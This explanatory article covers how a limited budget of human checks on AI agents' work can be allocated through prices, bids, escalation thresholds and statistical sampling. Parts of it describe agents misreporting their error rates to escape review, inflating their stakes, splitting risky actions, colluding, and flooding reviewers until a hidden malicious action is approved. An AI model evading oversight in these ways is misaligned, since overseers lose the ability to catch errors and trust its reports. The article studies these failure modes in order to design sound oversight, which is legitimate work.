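# Letting AI Agents Bid for a Limited Human Verification Budget

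## What a human check costs and what it is worth

Human verification of AI work means that a person examines what an AI system has produced, or is about to do, before anyone relies on it. The need for it has grown with AI agents. These systems, usually built around a large language model, carry out a task over many steps by writing code, searching records, sending messages or running other software. One person can start a dozen agents in a few minutes but cannot read everything they write, so there has to be some way to choose which outputs the person checks. One proposal is to let the agents compete for checks by giving up something of value in return.

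Most of the theory for such a market comes from other fields. Economists in mechanism design (designing rules for participants who know things the rule-maker does not) worked out how auctions behave. Roboticists studied operators who supervise several machines at once, and statisticians studied which items to inspect. Researchers in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is more than their supervisors can check, studied debates between models. Very little of this work concerns language models that bid for a reviewer's time, so applying its proofs and experiments to them requires some care.

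The shortage of human attention is easiest to see inside an AI company. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive agents at the AI developer Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, cites the same study's finding that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude, the company's model, waiting for human input. Anthropic is an extreme case, and the 80% presumably includes time agents spent waiting overnight. Automatic tests do some of the checking elsewhere, but Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, conclude that agents' means of acting have expanded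 more convincingly than the evidence that anyone can verify the results without relying on the model's own account.

Foster (2026) describes the human's role as shifting from issuing commands to allocating attention in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. The *overseer* is the person or organisation that owns the outcome and pays for the checking. A *check* is one act of human attention to an agent's output, question or claim, and the *verification budget* is the number of checks, or hours of checking, available in a period. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats that budget as a hard limit, with a maximum load per reviewer and risk level. Once the load passes the maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

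Either the agent or the overseer can start a check. If the agent asks for it, that is a *request*. A request is an *escalation* when the agent pauses or flags a decision so that a human makes it, and a *bid* when the agent states how much it would give up for the check. If the overseer starts the check, whether or not the agent asked, it is an *audit*. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a design for software that runs on agents, has two triggers for audits: a specification lists actions that always stop for review, and a coordinating program calls in a reviewer when it detects unusual behaviour or rising cost.

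### The value of one check

Suppose an agent's output is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who looks at a wrong output notices the error with probability d. An error that gets through costs the overseer L, and the check costs c in human time. Without a check, the overseer expects to lose p × L. With one, the loss occurs only if the output is wrong and the reviewer misses it, which has probability p × (1 − d), and the overseer pays c in any case. The difference is

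value of a check = p × d × L − c

The part before the minus sign is the gross value. The formula assumes that catching an error prevents the whole loss and that reviewers never reject good work. If they sometimes do, the formula should also subtract the expected loss from those rejections.

The overseer has to estimate all four quantities, and c covers more than reading time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) includes separate terms for the interruption when a question arrives, the time it takes to answer, and each period in which a task stays unfinished. A question that an agent withdraws before anyone answers still counts as an interruption. The overseer can measure d directly by slipping known errors into the review queue and counting how many are caught, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, d = 0.8. The figure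 will not hold everywhere, since d drops when reviewers tire or when, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns, the material is dense, long and quick to arrive.

The probability p is hard to estimate. The agent often has the best evidence about it, because its working can show which steps were guesses, and this is the main reason to involve agents in the allocation. Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as wrong. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers (cautious, pragmatic and strict on compliance) and sort 125 actions of coding agents into safe, needing approval, or forbidden. Agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer classed 87 actions as safe, and the cautious one 45. Agreement among human reviewers might be higher or lower.

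Turan also set a penalty of 50 for letting a forbidden action through and 1 for sending a harmless one to a human. If an action can only be harmless or forbidden, and the reviewer never errs, a check lowers the expected penalty once the chance that the action is forbidden passes 2%. On the 125 actions, which Turan had weighted towards hard cases, the policy with the lowest penalty was for the screening program to send almost everything to a human. When the possible losses are this large, nearly every check is worthwhile, and there are far more worthwhile checks than the overseer's reviewers can do.

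### Four agents and two slots

Four agents have each finished a piece of work, and the overseer has time for two checks. A reviewer catches an error with probability d = 0.8, and each check costs c = 20.

| Agent | p | L | Gross value (p × d × L) | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 10,000 | 160 | 140 |
| B | 0.30 | 500 | 120 | 100 |
| C | 0.10 | 3,000 | 240 | 220 |
| D | 0.05 | 2,000 | 80 | 60 |

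All four checks are worth making, but the overseer can make only two. The overseer should check C and A, for a gross value of 400, or 360 after costs. Choosing the two agents with the highest error rates would mean checking B, the most likely to be wrong, and C, and would end up with 320. Choosing two at random yields 260 on average. Choosing the two largest losses also selects C and A here, but that rule would fail if A's error rate were 0.01, because A's gross value would then be 80, below B's.

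Scarcity also raises the cost of a slot. Checking A uses reviewer time worth 20 and prevents a check of B worth 100, so the slot costs 120. The comparison is this simple only because all the checks take the same amount of time. If A's work needed both slots, the overseer would do far better to check B and C instead.

### What the agents are after

If the overseer knew the true p and L for every output, they could choose which outputs to check by sorting the list. In practice, part of this information comes from the agents, and its reliability depends on each agent's objective, meaning whatever its training and instructions push its behaviour towards.

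Some agents share the overseer's aims, so they report their error rates as well as they can estimate them and give way when checking another agent's work is worth more. Wang and colleagues build in this shared aim by having a central controller make every decision to minimise the total cost across all tasks, which leaves only a problem of calculation.

Other agents pursue only the success of their own task. If B is such an agent, it benefits from a check without paying for it and has no reason to consider the loss that A might cause. If B reports L = 1,000 instead of 500, its gross value appears to be 240. A then drops out of the top two, and the overseer loses 40.

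Some agents gain from staying unchecked, perhaps because training rewarded whatever reviewers did not reject, or because their work contains something the overseer would stop. If C is one of these agents and reports an error rate of 0.01, its gross value appears to be 24, the slots go to A and B, and the overseer gets 280 instead of 400. Offering to sell C a check does not help, because C would rather pay to avoid one.

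In the last two cases B and C are *strategic agents*, meaning that they choose their requests and reports to serve their own objectives. Some evidence suggests that current models will do this when a rule rewards it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested language-model agents in markets where a rule assigns participants to places according to the rankings they submit. The agents misreported extensively under the Boston mechanism, which Boston once used to assign pupils to schools and which can reward a false ranking. Under *truthful mechanisms*, where no agent gains by misreporting what it knows or wants, they followed the theory's prediction of honest rankings even more closely than people do. The result is encouraging for fixing the problem through the rule, though the agents in those markets were not hiding their own errors from a reviewer.

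### What an AI can pay with

*Credits* are whatever an agent spends: training reward, points in a debate, part of an allotted budget, or money. Spending them influences an agent's behaviour only if its training or objective gives it a reason to conserve them.

Training reward is the clearest case of a penalty that changes an agent's behaviour. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earned more reward more likely, so if each request loses the model 5 points, it should learn over many episodes to ask only where the expected benefit of a check is more than 5 points. After training, deducting the same points in a log file doesn't affect the model's behaviour unless it learned to conserve them or follows an instruction to do so. Money works the same way. The agent's owner pays, and the agent limits its spending only as far as its training or instructions lead it to.

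An allotted budget constrains an agent's bids because whatever it spends on one thing is no longer available for the other things it could buy. *Inference Auctions* (2026) studies bidding for slots of AI computing time, where a bidder has a total budget of T × γ for T rounds and γ is the target spend per round. Truthful bidding is best within any single round, but a bidder who does it in every round can run out of budget too early, so the bidding software has to adjust to what is left. A bid for human review from such a budget would likewise measure how much the agent prefers this check to later ones, and bids from agents with unequal allowances would not be comparable.

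Even when agents care about the points they bid, their bids can put the checks in the wrong order. Suppose training deducts 100 points from an agent whose error gets through, whatever the damage, and deducts nothing if a reviewer catches the error. The most an agent should then bid is p × d × 100, which is 24 for B, 8 for C, 4 for D and 1.6 for A. B and C win the slots, and A, with 10,000 at stake, comes last. Penalties proportional to L would make the bids match the overseer's ranking, but then somebody would have to assess L, at least after the damage.

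### Manipulation and waste

An allocation rule can fail the overseer because agents game it or because it wastes human time. *Manipulation* occurs when an agent chooses its requests, reports or outputs to direct checks in a way that serves its own objective and leaves the overseer worse off. B and C did this by misreporting. An agent can also avoid checks by never escalating or by splitting a risky action into pieces too small to trigger a review. Agents can collude, for instance by vouching for each other's work or taking turns to bid so that neither pays much.

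The remaining form is flooding, which means sending so many requests that others go unread or reviewers stop reading carefully. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the screening program escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough to get the malicious action approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had sent about 100. The simulation assumes that the reviewer is perfect for 25 reviews and then gets worse, so these percentages illustrate the attack but don't measure how real people would perform.

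*Waste* is human time, or resources spent allocating it, that brings the overseer no benefit. Some of it is unavoidable. A check on C finds an error 8% of the time, so 92% of such checks leave the work unchanged, even though C is the best agent to check. The avoidable waste is the shortfall from the best choice. For example, a rule that sends the reviewers to B and D gains 160 when 360 was available. Reviewers can also sit idle if a fee is so high that no agent pays it, and leaving A's slot empty forfeits 140. Bidding can waste human time too. Transferring credits takes none, but if a reviewer spends 5 on reading each of four requests before choosing, the sorting costs as much as a full check.

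Picking two agents at random ignores every report, so no agent can gain by misreporting, but it loses an average of 100 of the 360.

### How far anyone has tried it

As of December 2026, no published system appears to let AI models bid for an overseer's review time. Related systems auction the agents' labour instead. In the Contract Net Protocol, an old method for sharing work among computers that Foster cites as a precedent, one machine announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer awards the contract. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) applies a similar method to language models, which bid to perform steps of a larger task. On a simulated news-research job, a market of small models recovered 82% of the accuracy gain that a larger model offered, at about a twentieth of the larger model's cost, or about a tenth including the market's own assessor.

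Agents already pay people. Humwork, a Y Combinator start-up, advertises a marketplace that connects a stuck agent to a human expert in under 30 seconds. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes a site where agents hire people at listed hourly rates, mostly for physical errands, and pay from a digital wallet. In both cases the agent is the customer, whereas a reviewer has to answer to the overseer.

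The precedent closest in purpose comes from research on people who supervise several robots. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 bidding mechanism by Costen and co-authors for sharing one person's help. It weighs the immediate benefit of that help against what the system learns about the operator's performance. For language-model agents, even the version without bids is unfinished. Turan lists as future work a policy that escalates based on the expected benefit of review and how much human attention remains.

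## When a single agent should ask for help

The simplest way to ration a reviewer's time is to charge the same price for every question. The overseer announces the price in credits, and an agent that wants an answer pays it. The agent doesn't have to report its error rate or the stakes, so it has nothing to misreport, but it must judge whether the answer is worth the price.

### The threshold

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a correct answer, whether it answers alone or asks a human expert. If it is right with probability s, it earns s points on average by answering alone. If the expert is right with probability h and asking deducts c points, the agent earns h − c points on average by asking, so it should ask when h − s is greater than c. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule as its benchmark. With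 an expert who is right 95% of the time and a deduction of 0.2 points, the agent should ask whenever its own chance of being right is below 75%.

For delegated work it is easier to count costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, compare the cost of a human's time with the cost of an error that gets through, and treat the human's answer as correct by definition. Acting alone then costs (1 − s) × the cost of an error on average, and the agent should escalate when

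s < 1 − (cost of a check / cost of an error)

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%, but it can be much lower. In a content moderation test, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) set the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an error. By the formula above, a review is then worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is below 36%.

For the four agents in the previous section, any price between 120 and 160 would lead A and C to ask for help and B and D not to, which is the best use of the two slots. The overseer would need a good idea of the gross values to find a price in that range. The method also works only if each agent counts the overseer's loss as its own. An agent that gains from staying unchecked would not ask at any price.

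### Searching, working or asking

An agent can often look for missing information itself. Wang and colleagues model an agent that lacks one requirement for its task, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, the agent can search old records for the requirement or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the manager a question, which stays open until the manager is free.

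Let p be the chance that the records contain the requirement (here p is not an error rate), and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = p × α × (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k)

The numerator is the probability that the requirement is in the records, that k searches missed it and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that k searches in a row fail, either because they missed the requirement or because the records don't contain it. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. The next search's chance of success falls to 0.15/0.70 = 0.21 after one failure, 0.14 after two and 0.08 after three, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the requirement.

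An agent that has finished all its other work needs two stopping points, one for searches before it asks and one for searches while its question is open. In the open period, if the manager is away, another search is worthwhile as long as

q(k) × (cost of an answer + cost of one period's delay / a) > cost of a search

where a is the chance that the manager is free in any period. A successful search saves the manager's answering time and an average wait of 1/a periods. In Wang and colleagues' example an answer and a period's delay each cost 1, a is 0.5 and a search costs 0.1, so searching pays while q(k) is above 0.033. It is 0.043 after four failures and 0.022 after five, so the agent stops after the fifth.

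The fee for interrupting the manager does not appear in that condition because the agent has already incurred it. Before asking, the agent can still avoid the fee, so the fee strongly affects when it should ask. The agent should ask at once if the fee is at most 1.5, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. With a question already open, it would give up searching before the sixth failure.

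Wang and colleagues prove that an agent should sometimes ask for help sooner when it has other work to do. The table gives expected total costs in their model when p is 0.5, one search settles whether the records hold the answer, the interruption fee is 1, and the other costs are as before.

| Situation | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |
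| One period of other work, question cannot be withdrawn | 3.60 | 4.00 |

An agent with no other work should search the records before asking the manager, because any time it spends waiting for an answer is wasted. An agent with other work should ask the manager first, because it can do that work while it waits, whereas searching the records would delay it. Asking first raises the chance that the manager ends up answering from 0.50 to 0.75.

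The last row shows that the best time to ask depends on whether the agent can withdraw its question. If it can keep searching while the manager is away and cancel the question when it finds the answer, it loses little by asking early. If asking hands the task over for good, the agent should search first. Withdrawal can therefore lower the total cost and still give the manager more questions to answer. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, withdrawal lowered the cost in every setting they examined and raised the number of questions the manager answered in 19% to 40% of them. The number of questions an agent asks is thus a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time. The model assumes that the agent knows p and α and that the manager's answers are correct, and it leaves out any other agents waiting for the same person.

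### Learning which cases the human handles better

The threshold rule uses one figure for the expert's accuracy, but people are better at some cases than at others. *Learning to defer* is the problem of training a system to account for this. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the problem to Madras and co-authors. A classifier predicts an answer, and a rejector decides for each case whether the classifier or the human answers. The training loss counts the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the human's mistakes on the cases handed over. The best rejector hands over a case when the human's probability of being right exceeds the classifier's by more than the price of asking.

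For example, a model might have a 0.60 probability of being right about a blurred photograph, compared with 0.55 for a human, and a 0.90 probability of being right about a sarcastic comment, compared with 0.99 for the human. A rule based on the model's uncertainty would send the human the photograph, but a rejector that has learned the human's strengths would send the comment, provided the price is below the 0.09 gain in accuracy.

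Such a system is hard to train directly because the number of mistakes changes in jumps, and gradient methods need a smooth quantity to minimise. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a smooth substitute for problems with more than two classes by treating "defer" as one more class. Minimising this substitute provably leads to the best rule if the model is flexible enough. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) replaces the single multi-class prediction with a set of yes-or-no classifiers to get more reliable probabilities. The guarantee is weaker for a restricted family of models, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* notes that training on these substitutes can miss a perfect solution even when the family contains one. The method also needs the human's answers on many training cases,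 which use up the same verification budget.

### Paying to see the reward

A check can also teach the agent which of its methods works, which helps with later outputs. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that see the reward for an action only if they accept a deduction from their total reward. The action's reward counts towards the total either way. In the simplest version, the agent chooses among several options over a fixed number of rounds without knowing their average rewards. It should look in the early rounds and then stop for good, because after a round without looking it knows no more than before and has fewer rounds left to use anything it learns.

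One more look rarely changes which option seems best, so an agent that values each look separately will see almost no value in the next one and stop too early. Krueger and colleagues' rule estimates how many looks it would take for the second-best option to overtake the best. The agent pays for another look if the total cost of those looks is less than a tuning constant times the loss it expects from committing now. For example, if each look costs 2, the estimate is eight looks and the constant is 1, the agent should keep paying while the expected loss is above 16. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat its rivals, but its performance held up better across different prices.

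An agent also learns more slowly when it has to pay for feedback. Over n rounds, its worst-case loss compared with always choosing the best option grows as n^(2/3), rather than n^(1/2) when feedback is free. Krueger and colleagues worked with small simulated problems, and nobody seems to have applied their rule to language-model agents paying for review. Still, their work suggests that p × d × L undervalues a check if the agent can learn from the verdict.

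### Whether language models ask at the right moments

Language models are bad at asking for help even when questions are free. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with a few facts removed or made unclear, such as how short a "quick" pit stop has to be. The agent could not work these facts out, but a simulated human supplied them if the agent asked about them specifically. Four leading models from early 2026 completed 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the missing or unclear facts. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about roughly 61%, but nearly half its questions were irrelevant, and it sometimes wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

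Charging models points to ask an expert does not make them follow the threshold rule. A study by You and colleagues gave seven open-weight models 2,291 multiple-choice questions under 54 combinations of charge and expert accuracy. At the highest charges, even a correct answer from the expert left the model with fewer points than a wrong answer of its own, yet the models still asked on 21% to 94% of questions. With no charge for asking, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% changed the rate of asking by −4 to +6 percentage points, while the threshold rule called for a rise of 42 to 72. Introducing a small charge made four of the models ask more often.

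Those models ran with reasoning off, which probably matters. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested Qwen3.5-9B with and without reasoning, and with and without telling it that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. It chose the lower-cost action 62% of the time with neither, 64% with the cost ratio alone, 62% with reasoning alone and 79% with both. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87% when it was given the cost ratio and reasoned more.

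Models used in robots show the same insensitivity to the penalty for asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) raised the stated penalty for a question from 1 to 10, with asking worthwhile only below about 5.3. Three models asked in essentially every episode at every penalty, and a Llama model asked in 19% to 29% of episodes across the range.

Some newer models choose their questions much better. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Each question counted as 1 to 3 units of attention, depending on how hard it was to read and whether the agent could have done without it. GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than 7 points of task reward (out of 100) per unit of attention, and no other model gained more than 3.3. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points, while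 GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ways to limit the questions. An instruction to ask sparingly reduced the attention used by only 16%. A cap of three questions reduced it by 36% and kept 80% of the reward that asking had added, and a cap of one reduced it by 73% and kept 49%. Questions beyond the third added about 1.8 points per unit of attention. An overseer who values a unit at more than about 2 points should impose a cap, and one who values it less should let the agents ask freely. The best cap also depends on the agent. When a unit was worth 3 points, the three most efficient models did best with a cap of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a cap of one.

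### Training with a price

Training can teach an agent to account for a penalty on asking questions, as long as the penalty suits the stakes. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, trained a model to work out which item a shopper meant. The model gained 1 point for a correct answer, lost 1 for a wrong one, and lost 0.1 for each question. Before training, it asked on 52% of the requests that needed no question and on only 26% of the ambiguous ones. It scored 0.486 points per request, less than the 0.584 it would have scored by never asking.

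With two items left, a guess earns nothing on average, while asking a question that identifies the right one earns 1 minus the question's price. The agent should therefore ask at any price below 1 and not ask at a higher price. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to ask too little even when the price is low. In one of five runs with a standard method, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed more.

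Imitating an ideal questioner worked much better, scoring 0.938. But such a model copies its examples, so it would not adjust if the price changed. Khebour and Krishnaswamy got 0.940 by freezing the imitator and training a small separate component to choose between the imitator's question and answer.

Rewarding good questions is another way to keep an agent from staying silent. Trinh and colleagues gave a model 0.3 points for each question that identified a gap and subtracted 0.1 for each that didn't, so a question was worth asking if it had more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The model also received a final reward based on the share of gaps it found, with nothing if it found none. After training on 120 tasks, it asked better questions and completed more tasks, and its questions also improved in the domain it had not trained on. The method requires knowing which questions are relevant.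 The benchmark's designers knew this in advance, but an overseer usually won't.

If the penalty for asking is too small, the agent learns to ask about everything. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) penalized agents only for questions beyond a set allowance. Agents with a larger allowance succeeded more often, but they also asked more questions than they needed.

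The most extreme results come from training models to abstain, which means declining a question without passing it to anyone. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts λ for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. Under this rule, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% if λ is 4.5. Che and colleagues trained a small model on a mixture of questions where answering everything lost points on average. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, although it still got 94% to 97% of them right when forced to answer. The penalties on hard questions had taught it to abstain in general. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the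 model kept answering the easy ones.

Penalizing needless abstention helps. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model without this penalty refused many questions it could have answered, and a penalty of 1 point corrected this better than a penalty of 0.5. If each abstention went to a human reviewer, a model without the penalty would presumably fill the queue with questions it could have answered.

Che and colleagues prefer to leave the decision to ask for help out of training. Their model answers every question and also reports a confidence r, which earns 1 − (Y − r)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, this score is highest when r equals the true chance of being right. A separate reward for correct answers stops the model from gaining by giving wrong answers with low confidence. The overseer applies the threshold afterwards and can change it without retraining the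 model.

### Calibration

An agent is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected loss, and that a larger bias raises it further. Suppose an error is as bad as using four checks, which puts the threshold for acting alone at 75%. An agent that overstates its confidence by 10 percentage points will then act alone even when its true chance of being right is as low as 65%. At 65%, acting alone loses the equivalent of 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 checks on average, while escalating uses only 1.

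They also measured how far eight models were from this ideal on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. They first told each model how accurate a simple statistical predictor was on each case, and estimated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. This threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models that tended to escalate regardless of the predictor's accuracy. They then withheld the accuracy figure and used each model's escalations to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with an average estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loan cases and 27 points too high for one group of comments, so an overseer has to test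 calibration separately for each kind of work.

Calibration is not enough if the agent ignores the price of asking. The seven models tested by You and colleagues asked more often when they were less confident, and after a statistical correction their confidence was within 2 to 6 percentage points of their accuracy on average. But they were bad at weighing that confidence against the price. In a further test with eight models, a separate program weighed the two and chose between the model's answer and the expert's. It earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. A version that used one overall accuracy figure for each model did just as well, so most of the gain came from applying the price correctly.

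A program that relies on the agent's stated confidence is still vulnerable to the kind of misreporting agent C used in the previous section.

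## Choosing what to check from uncertainty scores

The overseer can score every output for uncertainty and check the highest-scoring ones, without waiting for agents to ask. A score might come from the agent's stated confidence or from a second model that estimates how likely the output is to be wrong. Agents with high scores get more checks, so the score acts as a bid for which the agent isn't charged.

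### Active learning

Many methods for choosing by score come from *active learning*, in which a program picks examples for a human to label so that a model learns as much as possible from a limited number of labels. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011) describes the main selection rules. In uncertainty sampling, the program picks the example on which its model is least confident, which for a yes-or-no question is the one with a predicted probability nearest 0.5. In query by committee, the program trains several models on the same labels and picks the example on which their predictions differ most.

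A third rule, expected error reduction, estimates how much each label would improve the model. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of cases, and a label for one example would lower this to 15% if the answer is yes and to 19% if it is no. If both answers are equally likely, the expected error rate after labeling is 17%, an improvement of 3 percentage points. The program makes this estimate for every candidate, which takes a lot of computing, and picks the one with the largest expected improvement. The other two rules take less computing but can waste labels on outliers, as *A Survey on Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2018) warns, because they consider each example on its own.

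No rule reliably beats labelling at random. *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016) found real datasets on which each method it tested did significantly worse than random selection.

An overseer who reviews agents' work also has a different aim, to prevent losses. Among the four agents, ranking by chance of error alone picks B and C and misses A. Multiplying each score by the loss gives 300 for C, 200 for A, 150 for B and 100 for D, which correctly picks C and A. But A's place then depends on a very small score. If that score were 1.4% instead of 2%, A's product would be 140 and B would be checked instead. To estimate a 2% error rate with a standard error of a quarter of a percentage point, the overseer would need about 3,100 checks of A's work, even if reviewers caught every error.

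### Correcting AI estimates with human labels

The overseer can estimate error rates with fewer checks if an AI judge scores all of an agent's outputs and a person checks some of them. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two:

estimate = average AI score on all outputs + average of (human label − AI score) on the checked outputs

Suppose an AI judge accepts 90% of 10,000 reports. On 100 reports drawn at random, the judge accepts 91% and a human reviewer accepts 84%. The reviewer's rate is 7 points lower, so the estimate for all the reports is 90% − 7 points = 83%. This correction removes the judge's bias, but a bad judge makes the estimate less precise. A later version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the judge's scores by a weight λ. At λ = 1 the formula is unchanged, and at λ = 0 the estimate is the human reviewer's 84%.

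With n human labels and AI scores on a very large number of outputs, the variance of the estimate is A/n, where A is the residual variance, Var(human label − λ × AI score). A is small when the human labels vary little or when the AI scores track them closely.

An overseer with several tasks has to divide the labels among them. The *square-root rule*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, minimizes the total variance by giving each task labels in proportion to the square root of its residual variance, A. With residual variances of 1, 4 and 25 and a budget of 80 labels, the square roots are 1, 2 and 5, so the tasks get 10, 20 and 50 labels. The total variance is 1/10 + 4/20 + 25/50 = 0.8, compared with 1.125 for either an equal split or a split in proportion to the variances themselves. One more label lowers the variance of a task with n labels by about A/n². Under the square-root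 rule this is 0.01 for all three tasks, so the overseer gains nothing by moving a label from one task to another.

If tasks differ in importance w and cost per label c, the number of labels is proportional to √(w × A/c). Suppose each of the four agents produces a steady stream of similar work and the overseer has no AI judge, so the residual variance of a right-or-wrong verdict is p × (1 − p). To estimate all four error rates equally well, the overseer gives agent B 41% of the checks and agent A 13%. To estimate the losses, the overseer sets w to L² and gives agent A 47% and agent B 8%.

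The rule is designed for estimation, so it can send few checks to work that badly needs them. An agent that is wrong every time has a residual variance of zero, so a few labels are enough to establish its error rate. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a similar problem for an overseer deciding whether to accept a new version of a model, where the rule can give few labels to the prompts that matter most for the decision.

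The same idea works for single outputs. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) set each item's chance of being labeled in proportion to the expected size of the model's error on it. They divide each correction by that probability, so a correction to an item that had a one-in-ten chance of being labeled counts ten times. This keeps the estimate unbiased even if the uncertainty scores are poor. In their experiments on surveys, census records and protein data, the method sometimes needed at least 80% fewer labels than classical methods. Classical methods don't use AI predictions, so the choice of items accounts for only part of the saving.

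### Learning which tasks are hard

The overseer doesn't know the residual variances before any outputs are labelled. An AI judge's scores can substitute for them, but *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) found that this helps only when the scores track how much human verdicts vary. Otherwise, a group of outputs whose quality is still very uncertain can get too few labels.

Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, learn the variances from the labels as they arrive. Their method starts with a few labels for each task, three in the experiments. It then gives each further label to the task with the highest value of

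w × (estimated standard deviation + margin)² / (c × n²)

and updates that task's λ and residual variance. The margin turns the estimate into an *upper confidence bound*, a figure that the true standard deviation is unlikely to exceed, and it shrinks as the task gets more labels.

Without the margin, a task could look easy because its first few labels happened to agree. Suppose one task has an estimated standard deviation of 0.2 after 4 labels, and another has 2 after 20 labels, with equal weights and costs. Without margins, their values are 0.0025 and 0.01, so the second task would get the next label. With margins of 1 and 0.4, the values are 0.09 and 0.014, so the first task gets it instead.

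Ye and colleagues prove that, with a budget of B, the method's expected total variance exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times ln(B)/B². The best possible total shrinks only as 1/B, so the excess becomes negligible by comparison as the budget grows. The proof covers averages of labels that lie within known limits and assumes that each task's output distribution does not change. The experiments use a different margin, which the proof does not cover.

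In a simulation with 100 tasks and 2,000 labels, the method's total variance was 3.4% above the best possible, compared with 36.4% for an equal split with the same AI correction. The method matched the equal split's actual error with 18% to 23% fewer labels. It saved far fewer labels on a real survey, in which GPT-4.1-mini predicted the answers of about 2,000 people to 68 questions. With budgets of 2,000 labels or more, it needed 2.5% to 4.5% fewer. With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, the equal split did better, mainly because of yes-or-no questions. When the early answers to one of these were lopsided, its estimated variance fell, and the method gave labels to other questions while the estimate was still inaccurate.

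The savings were small partly because the questions were fairly similar. Their residual variances ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, so the ideal numbers of labels differed by a factor of only about three. When Ye and colleagues made importance, cost and difficulty vary together, the error was up to 40% lower than with an equal split. They list auditing AI output as a possible use but have not tested it. If the survey result carries over, an overseer who can make only a couple of dozen checks per agent should probably split them equally, unless the stakes differ a lot.

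### Choosing preference labels

Developers also use active selection when they train language models on human preferences. A person compares two answers to the same prompt, and the developer either trains the model on these comparisons directly or first trains a *reward model* to predict them.

The largest recent savings come from *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which collected answers from a pool of 30 models and tested ways of choosing which two to compare. Models trained directly on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with a large predicted gap in quality did better than models trained on 60,000 random pairs, a saving of at least five-sixths. For reward models, active selection needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset. In direct training, choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcome raised the average benchmark score by only 1.6 points, compared with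 4.6 for random pairs and 12.7 for the better of the two gap-based methods. Two answers of similar quality are the hardest to rank, but the model learns little from the comparison.

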